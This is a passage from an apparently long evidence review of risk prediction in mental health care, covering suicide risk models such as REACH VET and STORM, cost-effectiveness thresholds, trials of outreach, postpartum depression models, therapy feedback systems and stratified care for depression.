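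A team in Barcelona is trying to combine the two approaches in emergency departments. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for patients who come in for reasons other than suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It would check all of these patients' data but ask staff to screen only those it flags. The researchers are building models from almost 3 million visits in Catalonia. For each possible threshold, they will report the share of visits that would set off an alert, to gauge workload and likely alert fatigue.

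The project's advisers, who include clinicians, patients and carers, wanted general emergency departments to miss as few people as possible, and psychiatric ones to accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms. They also worried that people who attend often would set off the same alert every time, and that staff would stop trusting the alerts if nobody had decided who should respond. The team expects to publish its main results in spring 2027, but this phase will not test alerts on real patients. Staff have to type the patient's data into the prototype by hand, which could take longer than asking the screening questions.

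## Does acting on a score prevent suicide attempts or deaths?

No study has yet shown that acting on a risk model's scores prevents suicide deaths. Recorded suicide attempts fell among veterans in REACH VET, the largest such programme, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a large trial that used a questionnaire instead of a model, offering online help led to more self-harm than usual care alone.

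### How high does the risk have to be?

Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by the expected benefit exceeds the cost and harm of acting. Let r be the patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the coming year, e the share of attempts that the help prevents, V the harm an attempt does, and C the cost of acting, including any harm to the patient. The clinic should act if

r × e × V > C

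or, rearranged, if

r > C / (e × V)

For a group of flagged patients, r is the PPV, so this rule is the same as the earlier one, PPV > C / (B + C). They match because B, the net benefit of a correct flag, is e × V − C.

The risk at which an action becomes worthwhile depends on its benefits and harms, as an invented example shows. Count the harm of an attempt as 100 units. Suppose a phone call prevents 17% of attempts and does 0.1 units of harm through staff time and annoyance. It is worthwhile above a risk of 0.1 / (0.17 × 100), or about 0.6%. Now suppose a compulsory admission prevents half of attempts but does 20 units of harm, because the patient loses their liberty and perhaps a job or their trust in the service. It is worthwhile only above 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40%. On these figures, a clinic whose flags have a PPV of 5% should telephone everyone it flags but admit nobody on the flag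 alone. If the help prevents no attempts, no risk is high enough to justify it, however accurate the model.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) added real costs to this kind of calculation in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, the simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss. It follows US adults with a primary care doctor over their lifetimes and compares usual care with giving flagged patients either a safety plan and about four follow-up calls or about 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health).

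| | Safety plan and calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fall in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed, suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed, suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

These PPVs look very low, and the cost per prevented attempt is substantial. At a PPV of 0.8%, about 8 of every 1,000 flagged patients would attempt suicide within the year, and the calls would prevent 1.3 of those attempts. Assessing and calling all 1,000 would cost about $172,000, or roughly $130,000 for each attempt prevented. Therapy would cost nearly the same per prevented attempt. Doctors already act on similar risks elsewhere in medicine. Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular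 heartbeat, when their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

At a limit of $150,000 per life-year, several existing models are accurate enough to make acting on their scores cost-effective. At 95% specificity, the veterans' model had a sensitivity of 26% and the Mental Health Research Network's had 48%. Both are accurate enough to justify phone calls, and the second is also accurate enough to justify therapy. At a stricter limit of $50,000 per life-year, the calls would need a sensitivity of 57%, which neither model reaches.

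The most doubtful input is how well the help works. The 17% comes from nine trials of people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 29%. If the calls worked half as well, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%. The simulation also assumes that 99.4% of flagged patients accept the calls. That figure comes from military personnel who already had suicidal thoughts or had made an attempt, and people called because of a computer's estimate may be less willing. When Ross and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested such help in outpatients whom a health service had picked out in advance. They therefore recommended pilot projects and called large-scale use of any particular model premature.

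A separate analysis found that using OxMIS in English mental health services could save money and slightly improve health, according to the review *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. In that analysis, patients with an estimated risk above 1% received extra care, so the result depended on the kind of cut-off that the developers of OxMIS had dropped from their calculator.

### REACH VET, from monthly score to phone call

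The Veterans Health Administration piloted REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) in late 2016 and introduced it nationally in early 2017. Its researchers had shown that a model with 381 variables could identify patients at high risk of suicide. They then used a method related to the LASSO to cut the number of variables to 61, so that the software could calculate scores quickly. The variables cover demographics, diagnoses, medication, use of health care and earlier suicide attempts.

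Each month, the software scores everyone who has received care from the service in the past two years and flags the highest-scoring 0.1% at each facility. Because the cut-off is local, a patient flagged at one hospital might not be flagged at another with more high-risk patients. A coordinator at the facility finds the flagged patients on a dashboard and contacts a clinician who knows each one. The clinician reviews the patient's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or more frequent contact, contacts the veteran and records what was done. The service recommends specific treatments but does not require any, so care varies among flagged veterans.

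According to figures in McCarthy's presentation, clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and reached 74% of those, so they spoke with about a third of all flagged veterans. That share rose to about 61% by December 2018 and about 88% by September 2021. Any evaluation that covers the early years therefore includes many patients for whom the programme did little or nothing.

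### Fewer recorded attempts, but how many fewer?

Comparing flagged patients before and after the flag would make almost any programme look successful because of regression to the mean. People tend to enter the top 0.1% of risk scores at a bad time, often just after an attempt or hospital admission, and many then improve without extra help.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with it by applying a triple-differences design to data from 173,313 people. The first difference is the change in each group from the six months before the flag to the six months after. The second compares that change in the top 0.1% with the change in the next 0.2%, a high-risk group that the programme did not flag. The third compares the result with the same calculation for 2014 and 2015, before the programme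 existed, for which the researchers ran the model on old records. The table gives the changes in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, in percentage points.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET (2017–2018) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET (2014–2015) | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Difference between periods | | | −2 |

In 2014 and 2015, the share fell by 7 points among the highest-risk patients, although nobody was acting on their scores. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the full 10 points to REACH VET, whereas the triple difference attributes only 2.

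The paper's main result is a 5% reduction, meaning a difference of 5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Among the 40,816 flagged patients, 5 points would mean about 2,000 fewer people with a recorded attempt over six months, and the unadjusted difference of 2 points would mean about 800. Oddly, the adjustment more than doubles the estimate. A patient's sex and age when flagged are the same in both six-month periods, so adjusting for them in a simple linear model would not alter the average change. The larger figure is probably due partly to the paper's non-linear model. McCarthy and colleagues do not explain the gap, and 2 points is the safer figure.

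Even the smaller figure depends on the groups having followed similar trends before anyone was flagged. For most outcomes, including attempts, the trends still differed slightly after the triple-difference adjustment. McCarthy and colleagues describe these differences as close to zero, but the 2-point effect is also small, so they could account for some of it.

The outcome also depends on staff reporting attempts. In his presentation, McCarthy says staff reports identify only about one in three suicide deaths among the service's patients, and they may well miss many attempts too. McCarthy and colleagues argue that this reliance on reports makes the programme look less effective than it is, because staff pay closer attention to flagged patients and so hear of more of their attempts. That is plausible, though reporting may also have changed between 2014 and 2018 for other reasons.

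The programme's effects on care were modest. Flagged veterans completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments on average over six months and missed a slightly smaller share of booked appointments. They had 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients and slightly fewer emergency visits. Among those without a safety plan from the previous two years, 16.8% received one, compared with 12.8% of similar patients before the programme. The total number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

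### No effect found on deaths

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on suicide deaths within six months. Among patients in the top 0.1%, 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) died by suicide during the programme, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period. With so few deaths, the study could have missed a worthwhile effect. A 10% reduction would have meant eight or nine fewer deaths, and the researchers calculated that detecting it would take at least 430,598 observations.

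Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, extended the analysis to patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed them for up to two years. They again compared the top 0.1% with the next 0.2%, before and during the programme, using 266,246 observations. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people in two groups die by suicide.

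| Follow-up | Top 0.1% v next 0.2%, before REACH VET | Top 0.1% v next 0.2%, with REACH VET | Ratio of the two (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

If REACH VET prevented suicides, the gap between the two tiers should have narrowed, making the ratio in the last column less than 1. The ratio was above 1 at 6 and 12 months and slightly below 1 at 24 months, and all three results are compatible with no effect. If the comparison is fair, a fall in suicides of more than 6% is unlikely at 12 months, but a fall of up to a third remains possible at 24 months. Dent and colleagues also found no effect on deaths from all causes. They warn that the analysis may not have fully accounted for differences between the groups over time.

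To explain why attempts might fall but not deaths, Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die by suicide, who are older, more often male and in poorer physical health than those who survive an attempt. The fall in attempts may also have been smaller than reported, or deaths may have fallen by too little to detect.

More data will not easily settle the matter. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide deaths over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many observations as they had. Yet a much smaller effect could justify the programme. If the flagged veterans' six-month suicide rate of 0.28% continued for a year, it would reach about 0.55%, roughly eight times the minimum PPV for suicide deaths at which Ross and colleagues consider phone calls cost-effective. At that risk,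 calls at the same price would be cost-effective if they prevented only about 2% of suicides. REACH VET probably costs more per patient because a clinician also reviews each case, but even at three times the price it would need to prevent only about 6%. Detecting a 2% fall, or an equally small rise, would take about 35 million patients, and the service has little more than 6 million.

The service introduced a second version of the model in June 2025, so these evaluations all concern the old one.

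### STORM: a randomised test with a puzzling result

REACH VET started at every facility at about the same time, so a randomised comparison was not possible. The service did randomise part of another programme, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which covers patients with an opioid prescription. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes a dashboard, updated daily, that shows each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event alongside recommended precautions.

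In March 2018, the service ordered its medical centres to have a specialist team review the care of every patient in the top 1% of risk. It later extended the reviews to the top 5% in a stepped-wedge trial, with each centre making the change on a randomly assigned date. The evaluation covered all 140 centres and 44,042 patients who were in the top 5% of risk but not the top 1%. It therefore tested a lower threshold for action.

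Teams reviewed 29.8% of patients after the switch to the lower threshold, compared with 4.2% before it. But over about four months, 12.2% of patients in each group had a serious adverse event such as an overdose, a fall or a suicide-related event. After adjustment, there was no clear difference between the groups in suicide-related events or any other type of event.

The adjusted odds of dying from any cause, however, were 22% lower after the switch (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). Without adjustment, death rates were almost the same, at 6.7% before and 6.9% after. A stepped-wedge trial needs adjustment because more patients fall under the new practice later in the study, when death rates may have changed for other reasons. Still, the size of the effect is hard to explain, because the switch led to reviews for only about a quarter more patients. If the reviews alone caused the fall in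 deaths, they must have prevented about four in five deaths among those extra patients. The label "very high risk" on the dashboard may have changed care in other ways, and patients did receive slightly more of the recommended precautions. But the researchers added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun, and they did not count suicide deaths separately. STORM is encouraging evidence for acting on a risk score, but it does not show that doing so prevents suicide.

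### When an offer of help made things worse

The clearest warning comes from a trial that selected patients using item 9 of the PHQ-9 instead of a risk model. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, randomised nearly 19,000 outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm. One group continued with usual care alone. The researchers also offered the second group care management and the third group online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to cope with distress and strong emotions.

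The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes two programmes, both delivered mainly through secure messages in the patient's online health record. In one, care managers contacted patients, assessed their risk and followed up on the care they needed. In the other, the skills programme, patients worked through interactive lessons while a coach sent reminders and encouragement. The researchers randomised patients before asking for their consent, so the results include those who never replied. The trial is therefore a realistic test of what happens when a health service contacts everyone it flags.

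Over 18 months, 3.1% of patients in usual care had a recorded episode of self-harm, fatal or not, compared with 3.3% with care management and 3.9% with skills training. The hazard ratio for skills training was 1.29 (97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64), so the increase was probably not due to chance, though it could be. Under a broader definition of self-harm, the hazard ratio was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) for skills training and 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) for care management.

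Nobody knows why skills training did worse. Part of the difference may be that more self-harm was recorded in that group, since patients in touch with a coach may have been more likely to seek treatment after harming themselves. SPRC, the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, notes in a summary that few patients engaged with either programme. If the lessons did harm, they must have harmed those few participants considerably. The harm may instead have come from the offer, for instance if a distressed patient took an online course to mean that nobody would see them in person. SPRC also notes that every patient had access to specialist mental health care, so the programmes might do better where usual care is worse.

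Simon and colleagues wrote that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk", as Psychiatric News (2022) reported. That is fair, because the trial tested two forms of help and not the questionnaire that selected the patients. But the trial weakens the economic case for risk models. Ross and colleagues had to take their estimate for phone calls from emergency patients because evidence for outpatients was missing. This trial tested outreach among outpatients, and neither programme showed any benefit. Even at the favourable end of the broader result, care management would have prevented 8% of self-harm, about half the effect that Ross and colleagues assumed for calls.

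Other trials suggest that more intensive help can work. *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans* (2026) tested Project Life Force, a group programme, in about 200 veterans at high risk. The main outcome included attempts that the person or someone else had stopped, as well as actual attempts, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.28). The researchers decided only afterwards to analyse actual attempts separately. In that analysis, 14.9% of those in the programme attempted suicide over a year, compared with 26.4% of those who received only their usual treatment.

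*Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth* (Asarnow, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the idea behind risk scores. The intensity of young people's treatment depended on their level of risk. UCLA Health reports that their risk of self-harm over 12 months was 54% lower than that of young people in a programme to improve ordinary care. Nobody in either group died. The comparison does not separate the benefit of matching treatment to risk from the benefit of the treatment itself, so the same treatment might have worked just as well for young people chosen in another way.

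### Trials that act on a model's score

The most direct test of a suicide risk model is a stepped-wedge trial that Stumbo and colleagues describe. It covers about 395,000 patients in more than 50 mental health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health. Each clinic starts with its usual screening and, on a randomly assigned date, begins to show clinicians a flag from the Mental Health Research Network model. The researchers expect the model to flag 4% to 5% of patients. The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit.

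The trial does not prescribe any treatment after a flag. The researchers expect identifying patients to reduce attempts only if more patients then receive care, so they will also count safety plans, follow-up contacts and therapy visits. If attempts do not fall, these counts should help show whether clinicians ignored the flags or offered care that did not work.

The trial may be too small to detect a realistic effect. According to its protocol, it can detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the rate of attempts, but the expected rate is only 0.6% of patients within 90 days, so the rate across all patients cannot fall by that much. The 1.5 points may refer to flagged patients. In the model's original data, attempts followed 5.4% of the visits with the top 5% of scores, so a fall of 1.5 points would mean preventing more than a quarter of those attempts. The effect across all visits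 would be much smaller. If the model flagged 44% of the patients who will attempt suicide, and every flag led to help as effective as the calls in Ross and colleagues' simulation, attempts would fall by about 7%, from 6.0 to 5.6 per 1,000 patients. The true effect would probably be even smaller, because these clinics already screen their patients and many of those flagged will be getting help anyway.

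The trial-listing site DecenTrialz gives 1 January 2026 as the end date. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

The US Army is using predicted risk to recruit soldiers for trials. *SAFEGUARD* (2026), a review of the Army's prevention programme, describes two forms of help for soldiers whom a model identifies as high-risk. Operation Life Force offers remote group training in dialectical behaviour therapy skills to soldiers identified at their annual physical examination, and Pathfinding offers remote case management to those leaving a psychiatric hospital.

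In *A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army*, Paine, Maggio and colleagues describe the model behind Operation Life Force, which is now in a randomised trial at Fort Hood in Texas. They built it from 1.9 million annual health assessments of 668,684 soldiers. Only 0.2% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour when asked at these assessments. The model separately predicts suicide attempts (AUC 0.81) and suicide deaths (AUC 0.72) over the following two years. The 10% of assessments with the highest predicted risk of an attempt accounted for 46.5% of attempts.

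Soldiers' predicted risk of attempting suicide was only weakly correlated with their predicted risk of dying by suicide (0.29), so a programme that recruits those at high risk of an attempt will miss many at high risk of death. The trial of Operation Life Force will still be important, because the programme teaches skills from the same therapy as the online programme that increased self-harm in the trial by Simon and colleagues. The Army teaches these skills in live groups, which may lead to a different result.

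### Changing the whole clinic

Health services can also try to improve suicide care for everyone who attends. The best known approach is Zero Suicide, which begins with routine screening. Patients who screen positive have a full risk assessment, and those found to be at risk receive a safety plan, advice on making their surroundings safer and treatment aimed at suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Zero Suicide can use a risk model, but the health systems studied so far have mostly relied on item 9 and the Columbia scale.

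*Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates in Outpatient Mental Health Care* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025) examined six US health systems from 2012 to 2019, four of which introduced the model during that time. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in monthly rates before a change with the trend after it. The outcome combined suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days.

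| System | Start | Monthly trend before, per 100,000 patients | Change in trend after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2017 | +0.44 | −0.69 |
| B | April 2019 | −0.11 | −0.65 |
| C | April 2017 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| D | October 2016 | −0.24 | +0.23 (could be chance) |

The trend improved in three of the four systems, and suicide deaths also declined in systems B and C. In 2019, staff screened patients at 73% of visits, assessed 77% of those who screened positive, and gave a safety plan or safety advice to 82% of those whose assessment confirmed a risk. By comparison, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington rarely completed an assessment when only the risk model had flagged the patient.

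It is much less certain that the package caused the improvement. System A's trend before the package began implies that its rate more than quadrupled in six years, from about 9 to 40 per 100,000. Such a rise is more likely to reflect changes in recording than in behaviour, especially as US hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes in October 2015. System B had less than a year of data after the package began, and its rate was already falling. The researchers had hoped to compare systems that had introduced the package with those that had not, but their earlier trends differed too much. The rates are also surprisingly low. In Simon and colleagues' earlier study of some of the same health systems, the 90-day rate was about 620 per 100,000 specialty visits. Counting patients instead of visits would explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

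Richards, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care*, analysed a randomised trial of a similar package in 19 primary care practices in Washington State. The practices introduced screening, risk assessment and safety planning at randomly assigned dates (a stepped-wedge design). After the change, 4.5 in every 10,000 patients attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit, compared with 6.0 before it, a fall of about 25%. The random dates make this better evidence than the Zero Suicide study. But the practices introduced a programme for substance use at the same time, which may account for some of the benefit. They also selected patients by questionnaire, so the trial supports asking about suicidal thoughts and following up the answers, but it did not test whether using a risk model would prevent additional attempts.

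## What can prediction do in the care of depression?

Trials of suicide prevention need huge numbers of patients because suicide attempts and deaths are rare. Depression is far more common, so it is easier to predict and to study in trials. Researchers would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% fall in suicide deaths among flagged veterans. Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* that 776 patients would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who respond to an antidepressant. Detecting a rise from 40% to 44%, also a relative change of 10%, would take about 4,800.

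Patients can also complete the PHQ-9 every week, so clinicians can soon see whether a prediction was right and change the treatment if it was not. Several treatments work, and they differ in intensity and side effects, so a prediction can help clinicians choose between them. A false alarm also usually does less harm, because it may mean only that someone gets more therapy than they needed. However, the outcome is usually measured by the patient's own answers to a questionnaire, which are easier to influence than a count of deaths.

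### Finding people who are or will become depressed

Much of the recent work on health records concerns depression after childbirth. Clinicians typically ask about symptoms at a visit six to eight weeks after delivery, so a model that estimates the risk before a patient leaves hospital could help her get care sooner. Mass General Brigham's *Machine Learning Model Helps Identify Patients at Risk of Postpartum Depression* describes such a model, built from the records of 29,168 patients with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who gave birth at eight US hospitals between 2017 and 2022. The researchers fitted the model on about half of the patients and tested it on the rest.

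The AUC was 0.72, lower than for most of the suicide models. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 9.2% of the patients developed postpartum depression within six months, and the PPV was 28.8% at 90% specificity. At that PPV, there are about two and a half false alarms for each correct flag. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4, compared with about 10 for a typical suicide model. The PPV is still nearly five times the pooled 6% for suicide, because postpartum depression is much more common.

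Mass General Brigham also describes the model as effective in ruling out postpartum depression in 90% of cases. The 90% appears to be the specificity, which is the share of patients who did not become depressed that the model correctly left unflagged. Of all the patients the model did not flag, 7.8% became depressed, not much below the 9.2% for the whole group. The model missed roughly 60% to 65% of those who became depressed, so a hospital could not safely use it to decide whom to stop screening.

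The outcome measure can miss depressed patients. The researchers counted a patient as depressed if she had a mood disorder diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a positive result on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for new mothers. A depressed woman who hides her symptoms and gets no treatment is therefore counted as not depressed. *‘I Was in Fear’*, a report by the Californian public broadcaster KQED, found that some mothers hide symptoms on screening questionnaires because they fear losing their children.

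External validation can also be less demanding than the term suggests. *Development and external validation of an explainable XGBoost model* (2026) tested a Chinese model on a separate group of patients, but lists as limitations that both groups came from hospitals in the same region and that the second contained few cases. The model predicts whether women will score 9 or more on the Edinburgh scale, which is a questionnaire. The study did not include a diagnostic interview, and a clinician would not diagnose depression in some of the women above the cut-off.

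A 2026 article, *Putting equity first*, reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.90 for models of postpartum depression, but warns that even a good model can produce many false positives when only 10% to 20% of women are affected. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a PPV of 31% at a base rate of 10%, and 50% at 20%. That is a lot of false alarms if every flag leads to treatment, but it may be acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation and an earlier questionnaire.

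Some hospitals have moved towards routine use. *Preparing for the bedside*, by Liu, Joly and colleagues, describes preparations to build an externally validated model into a health system's records. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Clinician Tool Flags Pregnant Patients at Risk for Postpartum Depression* describes a tool that already works inside the hospital's record system. It flags patients at medium or high risk during pregnancy and shows the clinician the score, the factors behind it and suggested interventions. Showing the factors addresses a complaint from clinicians who used the suicide models and could not see what had produced a score, but it does not establish that the tool reduces depression.

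A trial at Massachusetts General Hospital may answer part of this question. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, researchers planned to start randomising patients to early or routine screening in June 2026 and to finish collecting the main results in June 2027. Clinicians will know which patients are screened early but won't see the model's risk estimates. The trial can therefore show whether early screening helps, and perhaps whether it helps high-risk patients more, but not whether giving clinicians the score helps. Syfrah also lists a study of an automated process in the health record for detecting risk, with only 160 participants planned at three sites.

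Voice and phone data are at an earlier stage. *Putting equity first* mentions models that add sleep and activity data from wearable devices, and pilot projects that analyse speech and facial expressions during remote appointments. A pilot can show that the software runs and that patients tolerate it, but someone needs to test the tool on new patients and report the PPV before a clinic relies on it. Suicide research gives some reason for caution, since wristband data predicted young adults' suicidal ideation poorly, while their own answers predicted it well.

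### Warning therapists when treatment is off track

Therapists are not good at spotting patients who are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians named 3 of their 550 patients as likely to deteriorate. By the end of therapy, 40 had deteriorated. Feedback systems are meant to correct this optimism by comparing each patient's symptoms with those of similar past patients.

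The largest English test of the idea is Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*. It took place in eight organisations within Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), the national programme of talking therapies. Patients there complete the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, before every session. The system works as follows:

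1. The developers grouped past patients by how severe their symptoms were at the start.
2. For each group, they fitted a curve to the scores over successive sessions. This is the expected recovery curve.
3. Around the curve they drew an 80% prediction interval, a band that should contain about 80% of similar patients' scores at that session.
4. If a new patient's score is above the top of the band, the therapist sees a red signal.

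About one typical patient in ten would score above the top of such a band at any given session. But over six sessions, a patient completes each of two questionnaires five times after the first, which gives ten chances of a signal. In the trial, 57.7% of patients were off track at some point. Red signals are therefore fairly common in therapy, and a service that treated each one as an emergency would soon be overwhelmed.

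The researchers randomised 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients. Therapists in the feedback group saw the curves and signals and attended 6.5 hours of training. When a signal appeared, they were meant to discuss it with the patient, look for whatever was blocking progress, and take the case to their supervisor. The other therapists saw ordinary graphs of the scores. The table separates patients who were ever off track from those who never were. The figures for patients who were never off track come from subtracting the published numbers.

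| | Reliably improved | Reliably deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Off track, usual care (610) | 52% | 11.1% |
| Off track, feedback (678) | 61% | 6.5% |
| On track, usual care (447) | 70% | 1.8% |
| On track, feedback (498) | 77% | 1.0% |

"Reliably" means by more than the questionnaires' ordinary measurement error, which is 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7. The usual-care rows show how well the signal predicts, because those therapists never saw it. It identified 68 of the 76 patients who deteriorated, a sensitivity of 89%. Part of that is automatic, because someone whose symptoms have got much worse will also be above the curve. Only 11% of the off-track patients deteriorated (the PPV), and more than half improved without any warning to their therapist.

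The best evidence that the warnings helped is that off-track patients deteriorated less often in the feedback group than in usual care. After adjustment, the odds of deteriorating were 1.73 times as high in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.54). The feedback group had between four and five fewer deteriorations for every 100 off-track patients. The difference in improvement was less clear and could have been due to chance. On-track patients also improved more often in the feedback group, although they had set off no warnings, which suggests that some of the raw difference between the groups came from the patients, the therapists or the training.

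Feedback had a smaller effect on average symptoms than the reported effect size suggests. Delgadillo and colleagues report d = 0.23 for depression in off-track patients, meaning that average scores after treatment differed by 0.23 standard deviations. But the off-track patients in the feedback group had started treatment with scores about a point lower. In the adjusted model, the difference was about 0.8 points on the 27-point PHQ-9, or roughly 0.12 standard deviations. Across all patients, the trial found no clear effect on symptoms. The benefit is small, but feedback takes little effort to provide, because the software is automatic and the training takes a day.

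This is broadly in line with other research. de Jong and colleagues, who include several of the trial's researchers, cite a meta-analysis of 58 studies with an average effect of 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 for those off track. The effects were larger, between 0.35 and 0.49, when therapists who were warned that a patient was off track also received practical tools for working out what was wrong. Many of the studies are weakened by using the same questionnaire to provide feedback and to measure success. Patients who review a graph of their scores with the therapist every week know the scores are supposed to fall, which may influence their answers.

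The review also found reasons not to use signals everywhere. Studies of people with severe mood disorders and of inpatients with personality disorders found no benefit and sometimes possible harm. A warning without advice on what to do may just demoralise the therapist.

A score without a prediction or a warning may help even less. Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues (2024), in *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9*, randomised 141 general practices in England and Wales and recruited 529 adults with new episodes of depression. In half of the practices, a researcher gave patients the PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis, doctors were asked to repeat it 10 to 35 days later, and patients received written feedback on their scores. After 12 weeks, the two groups' scores on the Beck Depression Inventory differed by only 0.46 points (95% confidence interval from 2.16 points better to 1.26 worse with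 the PHQ-9).

Only 41% of patients in the monitoring group had a second PHQ-9 in their doctor's records, so most of the repeat monitoring that the trial was meant to test did not happen. The pandemic was one reason for the difficulties. *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care* (2026), an interview study from the same trial, describes changes to how practices recruited patients and delivered the questionnaire. Quality of life was slightly better with monitoring at 26 weeks, and the trial does not rule out a worthwhile effect on depression by then. IAPT routinely gives patients the questionnaire before every session, which probably matters as much as the curves.

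### Choosing how much therapy to offer

IAPT normally uses stepped care. Most patients start with low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help in up to eight half-hour sessions. Those who don't get better move on to high-intensity therapy, which lasts up to 20 one-hour sessions. Stratified care is meant to save time by predicting at the outset who will need high-intensity therapy.

Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, compared the two in four services in northern England. They randomised the 30 clinicians who did the first assessments, and 951 patients took part. For the stratified group, a LASSO model used the patient's symptoms, daily functioning, personality traits, employment, and race and ethnicity to estimate the chance of full remission. Patients with poor prospects were classed as "complex" and recommended for high-intensity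 therapy straight away. Clinicians discussed the recommendation with the patient and could depart from it, but final decisions matched it 90% of the time.

| | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Received high-intensity therapy | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Depression remitted, all patients | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Depression remitted, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Depression remitted, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |

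Remission here means that a patient who began with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more finished below 10 and at least 6 points lower. Stratified care raised the odds of remission by 40% (95% confidence interval 4% to 87%) but did not clearly improve anxiety. It cost about £105 more per patient, which would probably be worthwhile for a service willing to pay more than £1,320 for each additional patient who improved.

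So the programme worked, but it's not clear that the prediction was the reason. Nearly twice as many patients in the stratified group received the more intensive treatment, and Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the result. The table supports this explanation, because the gain was clear only in the standard cases, whom the model had not singled out for more therapy. If the gain had come from spotting complex cases early, it should have been largest among those cases. Many standard cases went straight to high-intensity therapy anyway, probably because the software also applied national rules for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. However, the number of complex cases was small, so the trial could have missed a real benefit for them.

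There is a more basic problem with choosing treatment this way. The model estimates how likely a patient is to recover, while the service needs to know how much difference the longer therapy would make:

benefit = P(recovery with therapy) − P(recovery with self-help)

Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of recovery with self-help and 32% with therapy, and another has 50% and 65%. If therapy were allocated by predicted prognosis, it would go to the first patient, who would gain 2 percentage points from it, rather than the second, who would gain 15. In practice, patients with a worse prognosis may well benefit more from therapy, but a trial has to show this. A better test would give two groups of patients the same number of high-intensity places and use the model to allocate them in only one group.

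### Choosing an antidepressant

Around half of patients do not respond to the first antidepressant they try, and it can take four to six weeks to find out. The PReDicT test was designed to shorten the wait. It relies on the finding that antidepressants change how people interpret emotions before they change mood. Depressed people tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy, and the drugs start to reverse this early in treatment. Patients looked at faces for half a second each and named the emotion, once before starting the drug and again a week later. An algorithm used the changes in their answers and symptoms to predict whether they were responding.

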